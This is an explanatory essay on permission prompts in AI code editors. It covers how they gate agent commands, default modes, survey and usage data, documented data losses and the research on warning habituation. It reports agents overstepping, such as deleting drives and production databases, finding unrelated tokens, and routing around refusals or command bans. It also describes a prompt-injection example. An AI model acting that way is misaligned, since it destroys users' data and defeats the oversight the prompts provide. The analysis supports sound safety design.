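# Permission prompts in AI code editors: do they protect users or teach them to click through?

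## What a permission prompt in an AI editor asks, and when it appears

An AI editor is a code editor, or a coding tool that runs inside one, with an AI agent that can edit files and run terminal commands on the user's machine, fetch web pages and call outside services. A permission prompt pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or refuse one of these actions. Cursor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code) with GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Google Antigravity and Zed all have permission prompts, and most let the user turn them off. Makers and researchers disagree about whether the prompts protect users or come so often that they mainly train users to click "allow".

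### From proposal to execution

Suppose a developer opens a Python project in VS Code, Microsoft's editor, and asks the Copilot agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the test file. The language model behind it then proposes a command to reproduce the failure:

`cd billing && python -m pytest tests/test_invoice.py`

The model cannot run the command itself, so it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here the terminal) and gives its input (the command). Ordinary software in the editor then applies the user's permissions to the call.

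Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes the checks. Copilot's software may approve the command without asking if it only reads data or will run in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. A test run executes code, so it does not count as read-only. With the sandbox off, the editor checks the command against the terminal rules, which are patterns marked "true" (run without asking) or "false" (ask the user, who can still allow it). The editor splits the line at the `&&` and checks each half separately. The line runs without a prompt only if both halves match a "true" rule and neither matches a "false" one.

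No rule covers `python` in this project, so the editor shows a prompt with the tool's name and the full command. Zed, an editor with its own agent, also lists the privileges the agent is requesting and a reason. If a Cursor user has restricted the agent to the project folder, the prompt for a file outside it also gives the file's full path and explains why approval is needed.

What the command does depends on the contents of `test_invoice.py`, which the card doesn't show. A developer who wants to check them before answering the prompt has to open the file. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the model that reviews commands can open files on the user's machine itself, for example to read a script that a command would run.

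If the developer approves, the editor runs the command with the developer's own access to the machine, unless a sandbox limits that access. The editor then returns the output to the model, which proposes its next action, and the checks start over.

### What each answer commits the user to

"Allow Once" is the default button in VS Code's permission prompts for terminal commands, web fetches and file access. It approves the command shown but doesn't save the approval, so the same prompt appears if the command comes up again a minute later.

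When a user approves more than a single action, one click sets both how long the permission lasts and what it covers. In VS Code, a permission granted for the session ends with it. "Always Allow" survives a restart, and for terminal commands it adds an entry to the user's settings, which apply to other projects too. A terminal permission can cover the exact command or a prefix such as `npm run build` with any arguments after it. A web permission covers one host, and approving `https://example.com` does not extend to its subdomains or to the unencrypted `http` address. A file permission can range from a single file to the whole Git repository that contains it, although reading and editing require separate permissions.

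Answering "No" blocks the proposed action, but the agent can usually continue and look for another way to reach the same goal. Some editors also offer a permanent refusal. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, offers both one-time and permanent refusal in a prompt that appears in auto mode the first time its file tools try to read something outside the project. The user can allow that read and all later ones, allow only that read, refuse only that read, or refuse it and block such reads from then on. The last option changes a setting that applies in every later session, whatever mode the user chooses.

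Answering a prompt can also change the permission mode, the setting that determines which actions run immediately, which need approval, and who or what approves them. In Claude Code, the prompt for a terminal command may include "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and hands later decisions to an automated reviewer, a model that decides whether each proposed action may run. Cursor made the same switch easier to miss. In the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user with a July 2026 version reported that their chosen mode kept changing. According to the reply, the approval card had an "Enable Auto-review" box that was already ticked, so clicking Run changed the mode permanently. A reply in another thread, *Run mode not respected*, conceded that this "isn't clear enough on consent" and added that Cursor stops ticking the box once the user has cleared it.

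The widest gap between the question and the answer opens with interpreters. An allow rule is a saved instruction that lets every action matching a pattern run without a prompt. Suppose the developer, tired of approving test runs, chooses "always" and saves the prefix `python`. Both of these commands now run unprompted:

`python -m pytest tests/test_invoice.py`

`python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('billing')"`

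The second deletes the `billing` folder and everything in it. Python runs whatever program it is given, so permission to run `python` is permission to do anything a Python program can do, including reading a password file and sending it to a stranger. A separate rule requiring approval for `rm`, the usual deletion command, would not help, because the command doesn't use `rm`.

Editors can nudge users toward broad patterns. When a user of Kiro, Amazon's AI editor, chooses "always" for `git add contents/docs/`, the editor fills in `git add *`, which the user can narrow before confirming. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* reports that some users allowed `zsh` (a command shell), `npx run` and even `find`, and that these rules gave the agent more access than the users intended. `find` is a search tool, but it has options that delete files and launch other programs. When a session enters auto mode, Anthropic's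 Claude Code suspends broad rules such as `Bash(python*)`, because they allow arbitrary code execution, and keeps narrow ones such as `Bash(npm test)`. This is only a partial remedy, because Claude Code restores the broad rules when the user leaves auto mode and goes back to answering prompts.

Even a narrow rule that allows only `npm test` can let an agent run other commands, because `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file names, and an agent with permission to edit the project can rewrite that file. Agents can also get around rules that forbid commands. Zed points out that an agent can evade a ban on `git` by wrapping the command in `bash -c`, hiding it in a variable or calling it from Python. Microsoft calls its terminal rules a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

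### Four decisions that look alike

Approving an action, reviewing a code change, approving a plan and trusting a folder or tool server are different decisions, but each can end in a click on a button marked "yes".

Action approval comes before the effect, and it concerns one command, edit or network request. It is the permission prompt proper.

Developers usually review a code change after the agent has edited the files, then keep or discard it. Anthropic recommends its acceptEdits mode to people who prefer to work this way. Reviewing afterwards is reasonable for source code under version control because the developer can restore the earlier text, and OpenAI advises Codex users to commit often for that reason. However, reviewing the differences will not reveal that a command sent data to a server, or restore a file that was never under version control. The acceptEdits mode also allows more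 than its name suggests, since it lets `rm`, `mv` and `sed` run without a prompt on paths inside the working directory.

In plan approval, the developer accepts or rejects the agent's whole proposed approach before it starts. In Claude Code, the developer can send the plan back for more work, accept it and approve each edit by hand, or accept it and continue in auto mode. If the developer launched the session with bypass mode available, the last option leads instead to bypass mode, in which the agent acts without permission prompts. Approving a sensible plan can therefore remove all later permission prompts about how the agent carries it out. According to Agentpedia, an unofficial guide, Antigravity has a separate policy for plan review, which changing the permission preset does not affect.

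The earliest prompts are about whether the user trusts a folder or tool server. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex may start in read-only mode until the user says they trust the working directory. This trust matters because a project can include its own permission settings. A repository can contain a Cursor file that changes what the sandbox permits, and Cursor gives that file priority over the user's personal one, within limits that administrators and the company set. A repository can also make Claude Code start in acceptEdits mode, though Claude Code ignores project files that try to select auto mode or bypass mode.

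A tool server is a program that gives the agent extra tools, such as access to a database or an issue tracker, most often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*, enabling a tool only makes it available, and each use still goes through the approval settings. But VS Code has a separate checkbox that approves every tool from one server, so a user can approve all of that server's future tool calls before seeing a prompt for any of them.

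### Defaults and permission modes

When a prompt appears depends mostly on the mode a session starts in. The table lists the starting mode of each of the six products and the date when each source page matched the description. Five rows come from the makers' documentation, but the Antigravity row comes from weaker sources: a troubleshooting reply in *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, a thread on Google's developer forum, and the Agentpedia guide.

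| Product | Starting mode | What runs without asking the user | Other modes | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Auto-review (recommended default since 29 May 2026) | Calls on the user's allowlist, shell commands that fit in the sandbox, and calls that the automated reviewer passes | Allowlist; Run Everything | Cursor, 24 November 2026 |
| VS Code with GitHub Copilot | Manual permissions | Common read-only commands and anything an allow rule covers | Assisted permissions (automated reviewer); Allow all | Microsoft, 18 November 2026 |
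| Claude Code | Auto mode, in terminal and VS Code sessions | Reads, most edits in the working directory, and actions that the automated reviewer passes | Manual; acceptEdits; plan; dontAsk; bypassPermissions | Anthropic, 24 November 2026 |
| OpenAI Codex | Auto preset: sandbox plus approval on request | Reads, edits and commands inside the workspace, without network access | Read-only; Auto-review; full access | OpenAI, 7 June 2026 |
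| Google Antigravity | Unconfirmed | In Sandboxed mode, work inside trusted folders | Full access; separate terminal settings, including Request Review and Always Proceed | *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken* and Agentpedia, both undated |
| Zed | Sandbox on for the terminal and fetch tools (since release 1.14) | Terminal commands that stay inside the project, leave `.git` alone and need no network | Per-command rules for the terminal | Zed, 5 August 2026 |

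The Codex page is the oldest of the makers' documents, but it matches Microsoft's November description of Codex inside VS Code. In both, the agent works freely inside the workspace but asks before going outside it or using the internet.

Of the five products with a confirmed default, only VS Code with Copilot still asks the user by default to approve every command that no rule or built-in exception covers. Claude Code and Cursor start with an automated reviewer, while Codex and Zed start with a sandbox. The shift is recent. Cursor deprecated its "Ask Every Time" mode on 22 May 2026, a week before it made Auto-review the recommended default, though a user can recreate the old behaviour with an empty allowlist. Claude Code made auto mode the starting mode on every plan in version 2.1.283. Earlier versions started in auto mode only on some paid plans, and runs without a user at the keyboard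 still start in Manual mode unless the user sets another.

Prompts still appear in these modes, but less often and in different situations. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* lists the editor's checks in order: the allowlist, then the sandbox, then the reviewer, which can allow the call, try a different approach or prompt the user. Separate protections in Cursor can require approval for browser actions, file deletions and changes outside the project, even in a mode that would otherwise let them run.

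In Claude Code's auto mode, the user still sees a prompt for any action they have marked "ask". If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and ordinary prompts return until the user approves one. Commands that would delete the home directory or another critical location trigger a separate prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers in that time, Claude Code refuses the command, which suits a tool that people leave running unattended.

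### What an outside survey found

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026), of the University of Washington, compared what makers intend, as recorded in their documentation, with how agents behave. They reviewed 21 systems that let users set an agent's permissions: eight from peer-reviewed publications, twelve from preprints and one open-source project. They also tried five commercial agents by hand in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (a desktop agent), ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex.

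Of the 21 proposed systems, twelve try to reduce the user's work, for instance by predicting a policy from the request. Eleven express their policies in a formal language, and twelve enforce them with ordinary code or the user's own decisions rather than a model's judgement. None achieves all three aims, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Only three prompt the user for each decision.

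Four of the five commercial agents used that last method at least some of the time, and ChatGPT's agent mode gave the user no permissions to set. Michael and Roesner concluded that the products often force a choice between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that users can't inspect or control. In one case, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the permission for creating drafts was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as needing no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July 2026.

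The finding applies less directly to AI editors because Codex is the only coding tool among the five. Michael and Roesner discuss Claude Code but did not test it, and they note that its users can turn auto mode on and off. They found that Codex users could also turn its automated reviewer on and off, but only for all tools at once. The reviewer was off by default.

It is also harder to call the coding tools opaque. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's default policy, and a Claude Code user can print the full list of rules that its reviewer applies. Neither the policy nor the list shows how the model will apply it in a given case, so the complaint is still partly right. The choice between a prompt and a reviewer also leaves out the sandbox, which lets Codex work inside the project without either.

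### The harms a prompt is meant to stop

Michael and Roesner found that six of the 21 proposals have no description of the threat they defend against. A permission prompt in an AI editor could defend against three main threats, and each requires something different from the person answering it.

Overreach is when the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. For example, a developer asks the agent to fix a test, and the agent may try to merge the change into the main product or turn off the automatic checks that were failing. Users can spot this better than any software because they know what they asked for, and the overreach is often visible in the command itself.

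An honest mistake about what a command affects is harder to see. Take `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, which should empty a temporary folder. If the variable `DIR` is unset, the shell tries to delete everything from the root of the file system down. The agent is trying to do what the user wanted and the command looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show the value of `DIR`. Anthropic's Claude Code flags this pattern and suggests a form that stops with an error if the variable is empty.

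Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads to make the agent act against the user's wishes. Zed gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to review a stranger's contribution to an open-source project. The contribution alters `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for agents, to include an instruction to upload a secret key to the attacker's server. The user's request was harmless, and the attacker can choose commands that also look harmless. Microsoft splits web access into two approvals because of this threat in the older of its two agent systems for VS Code, which it plans to remove in February 2027. Users are asked to approve contacting the address, since that could leak data, and separately to approve adding the fetched text to the conversation, since the text could contain hostile instructions.

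There are four positions on who or what should catch these harms. Defenders of the prompt hold that the user should decide before anything irreversible happens, because only the user knows what they meant. Critics reply that many harmless requests teach people to approve without reading, so the prompt fails when a request is harmful. Advocates of sandboxing want the operating system to confine the agent, with prompts only for requests to act outside the sandbox. Others want an automated reviewer to make most decisions, because it does not tire, and to involve the user only when it blocks something.

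## The case that asking first protects users

Claude Code used to ask by default before every file edit and terminal command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the mode that has since replaced that default, but still called asking "a safe default". Defenders of asking first rely on four premises: the user knows things the agent doesn't, some actions can't be undone, a pause is minor compared with the loss it can prevent, and a person who decides can answer for the result.

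### The four premises

An agent has the user's request and whatever it has read since. The user also knows which database serves paying customers, and whether "clean up the branches" meant the abandoned ones or all of them. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where its agents misjudged things like these. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote Git repository. Another tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live production database. Abdelwahab makes a similar point on behalf of Railway, a hosting company, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that a person who types a command knows why they are running it, while an agent works from an interpretation of the task, which can drift.

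The user's knowledge matters most when nobody can reverse the action. Git can restore source code but not a customer database. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on how it is carried out. Until April 2026, a Railway customer who deleted a storage volume from the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion sent through Railway's API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. A prompt before a deletion like that gives the user a last chance to catch a mistake before the data is lost.

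The third premise is a comparison of costs, and a little arithmetic shows how far it reaches. Let *c* be the time a prompt takes, *p* the chance that the request would cause a serious loss, *q* the chance that the user refuses such a request, and *L* the size of the loss in working time. Asking pays when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the loss is one eight-hour day (28,800 seconds) and a prompt takes ten seconds. If the user always refuses the harmful request, asking saves time overall when more than one request in 2,880 would cause the loss. If the user refuses only half of them, the threshold rises to one in 1,440. The risk from a command that deletes a database volume easily exceeds both thresholds, but the risk from a command that lists the files in a folder does not. The premise therefore supports asking about a short list of dangerous actions much better than asking about everything.

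The last premise is that users are responsible for checking what they approve. Product Talk's *How to Use Claude Code Safely*, a guide for people without a technical background, calls permission requests the reader's checkpoint and advises, "If you aren't sure, say no." Anthropic's documentation makes users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. A user who may have to explain a deletion to colleagues has a reason to read the request.

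### What developers say they do

The argument only works if users apply what they know when a prompt appears. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) exam
ines how software practitioners make these decisions. The researchers interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and used the answers to design a survey. Of the 115 people who completed it, 107 went on to the questions about permissions. Twelve interviewees used Claude Code, seven used GitHub Copilot and two used Cursor; some used more than one. The survey did not ask which tools people used.

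The table gives the main answers from the 107. Respondents could choose more than one.

| Topic | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Handling requests | Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| | Skim them | 33.6% |
| | Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Looking harder | When the agent wants to write, delete or gain privileges | 76.6% |
| | When the request is unexpected | 63.6% |
| Looking less closely | Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
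| More likely to allow | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| Less likely to allow | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | Actions that don't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never allow | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Root access (full administrative control) | 56.1% |
| | Deletion | 23.4% |

As defenders of asking first would predict, people say they save their attention for actions that change something and compare the request with the task. One interviewee would probably allow a request that made sense for the task and decline one that seemed unrelated. Another described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, even though it was working in a confined environment. When an agent asks to delete something, this person asks it why and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it by hand.

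Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent from trying another way, though. The same interviewee was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask, and refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and took a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users specify whether they are refusing one action or an entire approach. A developer who refuses to let the agent open a password file may also want to rule out every other way of getting the password.

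The survey is weaker evidence about what people actually do. Salerno and colleagues did not watch anyone answer a prompt or collect logs, so the figures depend on respondents' memory and honesty. Professionals would also like to say that they read requests carefully. Admitting carelessness is less flattering and so more believable, and the researchers think the 33.6% who said they had grown less careful is probably an underestimate. The survey also doesn't show how much "harder" people look at deletions. Someone who normally approves at once but spends two seconds on a deletion could truthfully say they look harder.

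Other results also suggest overconfidence. In the survey, 73.0% of the 115 respondents said they fully understood how agents behave, yet almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the survey offered fixed choices while the interviewees answered in their own words. But people may find it easier to tick "full understanding" than to explain what the agent is doing.

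The sample probably leans toward people who care about permissions. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, where people with strong opinions are more likely to volunteer. The survey also skipped the permission questions for anyone who had not noticed agents asking for permission, which accounts for the eight missing respondents. Some of those eight may have turned the prompts off, and others may be the users who notice prompts the least.

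### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Usage data doesn't rely on self-report, and one comparison gives some support to the case for asking first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic was announcing a replacement for manual approval and used the gap to argue that many people click through permission prompts by reflex.

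A defender of prompts can argue from the same gap that people think about a request when it calls for judgment. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so the user can readily tell whether it matches what they wanted. Users who push back on plans are evidently not approving whatever appears on the screen. They may approve nearly all commands because nearly all commands are fine, and Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine ones.

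But plans may need correcting more often. A plan contains many choices, such as which library to use, which files to change and whether to write new tests, and a user who dislikes one may reject the whole plan. Suppose users object to each choice 3% of the time, the rate at which they reject permission requests, and these objections are independent. The chance of at least one objection in a plan with sixteen choices is then 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Users could therefore reject plans about thirteen times as often as permission requests without judging any part more strictly.

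The two rates aren't enough to choose between these explanations without the reasons for the rejections or the share of plans and commands that deserved rejection, and Anthropic published neither. Users also often reject a harmless plan because they want a better design. The 39% shows that users will interrupt an agent and send its work back when they have something to say, but not that they would recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic's own test with planted commands suggests that most would not.

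Even a carefully reviewed plan doesn't protect users from a dangerous step the agent adds later. Agents often add such steps when they run into an obstacle, as happened in one of the best-documented data losses.

### What a prompt would have shown

The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) describes a data loss that happened with prompts switched off. Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer from Greece, was using Antigravity to build a program to sort his photographs by rating. He had chosen Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking. While clearing the project's cache, the agent deleted everything on his D: drive, bypassing the Recycle Bin. According to the agent's later reply to him, the command had targeted the root of the drive instead of the project folder. Google said it was investigating. Tassos had copies of most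 of the files on another drive.

A prompt would have shown the command before it ran. A typical Windows command for this job is `rmdir /s /q` followed by a path. The `/s` deletes everything below that path, and the `/q` turns off Windows' own request for confirmation. If the path in the prompt had been `D:\`, Tassos could have seen the problem without being a programmer, because he knew what he kept on that drive. But he would have had to notice it among other commands, many of which he could not have judged because he knew only a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript. And if the path only went wrong when the shell processed the command, the prompt might have shown a sensible folder.

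The second loss happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a request to Railway's API. Nine seconds later, the production database and the backups stored in the same volume were gone.

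Railway asked for no confirmation. Crane and Abdelwahab both published the command, but neither mentions whether Cursor's own permission prompts were on. A prompt in the editor would have shown a line containing this:

`volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`

Crane could have refused it on the name alone, since he had not asked the agent to delete anything. The rest of the line would have helped him less, because the volume's identifier does not show whether the volume holds test or live data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If the agent had given that explanation beside an "Allow" button, Crane might have believed it.

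Crane also didn't know how much the token could do. He had created it to manage web domains and says that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but admits that the company did not make the right choice obvious. On either account, Crane would have lacked a fact he needed to answer the prompt. Railway recovered the data after two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

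Crane wants services to demand a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, for example by making a person type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message. Users would still be asked first, but by the service that holds the data. Railway instead extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. The delay protects users who would have approved the command by mistake. It also weakens the premise that some actions cannot be undone, because the service can sometimes add a way to undo them.

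A written instruction to ask first cannot replace a permission prompt. An agent can ignore the instruction because it is only text for the model to follow, whereas the prompt is part of the software that runs the command. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, an online coding platform, deleted a production database belonging to a customer named Lemkin, who had told it to seek permission before making changes, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and building a planning-only mode. Separate databases should keep a bad command in development from reaching live data, whether or not the user reads the command.

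Some losses would probably have happened even if the user had read every prompt carefully. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a Claude Code user who lost about 48,000 live files in September 2026, though the account comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The user had asked the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but point to other locations, here the live files. When the agent cleaned up the test area, it followed the junctions and deleted the live files. A prompt for that cleanup would have looked like a request to delete test files, which is what the user wanted. To refuse it, the user would have had to inspect the folders or already suspect the junctions.

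### Does a click make the user answerable?

A recorded click proves that someone using a particular account let a particular command run. It counts as consent only if the person could tell what the command would do and had a realistic chance to refuse. Crane could have given or withheld informed consent to the deletion of a volume, but not to everything the token permitted. The user with the junctions could have clicked "Yes" in good faith without knowing that the live files were at risk.

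Makers of AI editors have good reason to treat a user's click on a permission prompt as more meaningful than it is. In December 2025 a cost-tracking service at Amazon Web Services (AWS) was disrupted, which the *Financial Times* blamed on Amazon's AI editor, Kiro. Amazon blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, AWS added that Kiro "puts developers in control" because by default it requests authorisation before taking any action.

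None of these statements identifies an engineer who saw the harmful action and approved it. Amazon's defence was that Kiro can ask before acting and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Critics of the accountability premise can cite this as the shift of blame they fear, because a prompt can help the tool's maker even when there is no evidence that anyone had a chance to judge the action. The Decoder, summarising the *Financial Times*, reported that the AI tools had the same permissions as their operators and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a senior AWS employee who called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

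Amazon can fairly reply that somebody decides how much access an agent gets, and that an organisation will struggle to improve those decisions if it lets employees blame the tool. Defenders of prompts can add that professionals often answer for work they haven't checked line by line, and that users can refuse any request they don't understand. Product Talk's rule treats not understanding a request as a reason to refuse it. But a beginner who followed that rule strictly would refuse many of the commands an agent needs to run, and makers sell these tools partly to beginners. The Register notes that Google promoted Antigravity to hobbyists as well as professional developers.

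Responsibility also doesn't depend on a prompt. Tassos never saw one, yet he accepted part of the blame because he had trusted the tool. He blamed its maker for the rest, for having no guardrails against an obviously dangerous command. Approving a readable command is a fairer basis for holding someone responsible than choosing Turbo mode, because the user consents to a specific action rather than a general risk. But when the command isn't readable, a user who clicks "Allow" knows little more than Tassos did, even though the record makes them look better informed.

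There is also evidence that approvals can precede harm that nobody requested. Anthropic used a model to grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions that went through manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. The figure does not measure how common such harm is in ordinary sessions, and the grading model could have misjudged some cases. Still, it is evidence against treating manual approval as proof that the user wanted the result.

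Amazon's remedy supports a narrower form of the accountability argument. After the disruption, the company began requiring a second engineer's review before access to production. That reviewer is more likely to know the system than a hobbyist facing an unfamiliar command, and can concentrate on a small class of risky changes. Anthropic generally prefers automated review, but it also recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when the actions involve high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

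## The case that repeated asking teaches people to approve without reading

Critics of permission prompts argue that frequent requests teach people to answer "yes" without reading. An engineer who reviews a few risky production changes a week can treat each one as unusual, but a developer who approves an agent's actions one by one sees far more requests. Anthropic says Claude Code users face "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. The company reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that approval fatigue, the decline in attention to permission prompts as their number grows, "showed up within weeks" of Claude Code's launch.

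### How approving becomes automatic

The critics' explanation begins with habituation, the weakening of a person's response to a signal that repeats without consequence. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) describe a psychological theory of how it works. According to the theory, people form a mental model of a warning the first time they see it, then automatically and unconsciously compare each later warning with that model. If the two are similar, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the new warning.

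The developer in the first example asked Copilot to fix a failing test. At the first prompt, the developer reads the `pytest` command, decides it is safe and clicks "Allow Once". The tests run and nothing bad happens. The next prompt has the same layout and default button, and only the command is different. After thirty of these, the developer may recognise the prompt at a glance and approve it without reading the command, the one part that could reveal a problem.

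After a developer approves a command without reading it, nothing happens to correct the lapse. If the command was safe, not reading it only saved a few seconds. If it sent a password to a stranger's server, the developer may not discover the theft for weeks and may never connect it to the approval.

Clicking "approve" can also become a habit, an action that a familiar situation triggers with little thought. This differs from habituation, which weakens attention. Approving takes the same click or keystroke each time and lets work resume immediately, while refusing usually causes a delay. In a 2007 laboratory experiment cited by Vance and colleagues, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón randomly changed the positions of the buttons on a security warning. In risky situations, users ignored this warning less often than a conventional one. The experimenters credited reduced habituation, though having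 to look for the button would also interrupt a practised movement.

### Other reasons for a quick approval

Some people click quickly because they have judged that reading isn't worth the time. By the earlier calculation, spending ten seconds reading each request saves time overall only if more than one request in 2,880 would otherwise lose the developer a working day. A developer who believes that harmful requests are rarer than this has a sound reason to skip the reading.

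Developers can't easily learn from experience that harmful requests are so rare. If *n* requests have all been harmless, a common statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the harmful share at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to one in 2,880, a developer would need about 8,640 harmless requests in a row, or 173 working days at fifty prompts a day. If the possible loss is a month's work, the developer would need about twenty times as many requests. One week of harmless requests is therefore far too little evidence to justify approving prompts without reading them. The rule also holds only if future requests resemble past ones, and they won't if an attacker plants instructions in the next file the agent reads.

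Other users approve because they don't understand the command. Anthropic could rely on prompts in Claude Code because it expected the average user to be a developer who can read terminal commands. It did not expect this of people who use Claude Cowork for office work, and gives an example of a command they shouldn't have to judge:

`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

This command deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current folder and its subfolders. A user who doesn't already know that won't learn it by studying the prompt. Some users of AI editors are in this position, like the photographer whose drive Antigravity erased.

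The cause matters because the remedies differ. Fewer prompts should help a habituated developer, but they won't help someone who can't understand the few that remain. The causes should also produce different behaviour. A habituated person's attention should fall with repeated exposure, recover after a break and return when the warning looks different. Changing the warning's colour shouldn't affect someone who has concluded that reading it is a waste of time, and it won't help someone who doesn't understand the command.

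### Consent dialogs and phone permissions

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog, varying three features, on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They took response time and use of the online help as signs of whether users had considered their answer or responded automatically. Polite requests and button labels that presented the choice as voluntary reduced consent. Users accepted more readily when the dialog more closely resembled an end-user licence agreement, the legal text people often have to accept before installing a program.

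Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked similar. Their experiment is good evidence that a prompt's appearance affects how people answer, because they deliberately varied the appearance on a large scale. They did not follow the same people through years of agreements, so the training is an inference from that result. If the inference is right, a developer may bring that habit to a new AI editor and approve the first prompt almost as casually as later ones.

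Phone permissions show how hard it is to tell habituation from confusion. In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the user could only accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online, and interviewed 25 others and watched them install an app on their own phones. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of those interviewed, 42% did not know that the permissions existed.

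People also understood the permissions poorly. The survey asked each person what three permissions allowed an app to do, and only 3% answered all three questions correctly. In the laboratory, 24% of participants showed competent but imperfect understanding.

Felt and colleagues describe five steps in responding to a warning. A person has to notice it, understand it, believe it, care about it and act on it. Most participants failed at noticing or understanding. Someone who overlooked the permissions page may have tuned it out after many installations, or may never have learned what it was for. We can't tell which from this study because it did not track how attention changed with exposure. Low comprehension scores suggest that many users would have made poor decisions even if they had read every word.

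Some people did use the information. One in five laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when permissions made them cancel an installation, while more than half of the survey respondents claimed to have cancelled one for that reason at least once. The two groups were different people, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about surveys of self-reported vigilance.

### Habituation over days and weeks

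In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) measured the effect of repeated warnings using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres fell sharply after the second exposure to a warning and fell further with each later one.

A single session can't show whether a night's rest restores attention, so Vance and colleagues scanned participants' brains and tracked their eye movements over a five-day working week. They looked for two known signs of habituation, a weaker brain response to a repeated image and fewer pauses of the eye on something already seen. Attention to the warnings recovered at least partly between days, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week.

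The overnight recovery is hard to explain in any other way. If people ignored a warning because they didn't understand it, or because they had decided it wasn't worth reading, they would have no reason to pay more attention to it the next day.

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, also tested polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time they appear. The variations included adding a symbol, turning the background red, and making the warning jiggle or grow. Participants habituated to these warnings much less than to one that always looked the same, and the difference lasted through all five days.

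Brain scans and eye movements don't show what people decide, so Vance and colleagues added a three-week field experiment. Participants saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their mobile devices. Adherence to standard warnings fell substantially over the three weeks. Among people who saw changing warnings, it fell more slowly and was still high at the end. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the benefit at "20 percent more of the time", which could mean percentage points or a relative gain.

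This is the critics' best evidence from outside AI, because changing only how a request looked changed what people did. Novelty may not explain the whole gain, though, since a red background or a shaking box can also make a request seem more dangerous. How far a changing design could help with an agent's prompts is a separate question.

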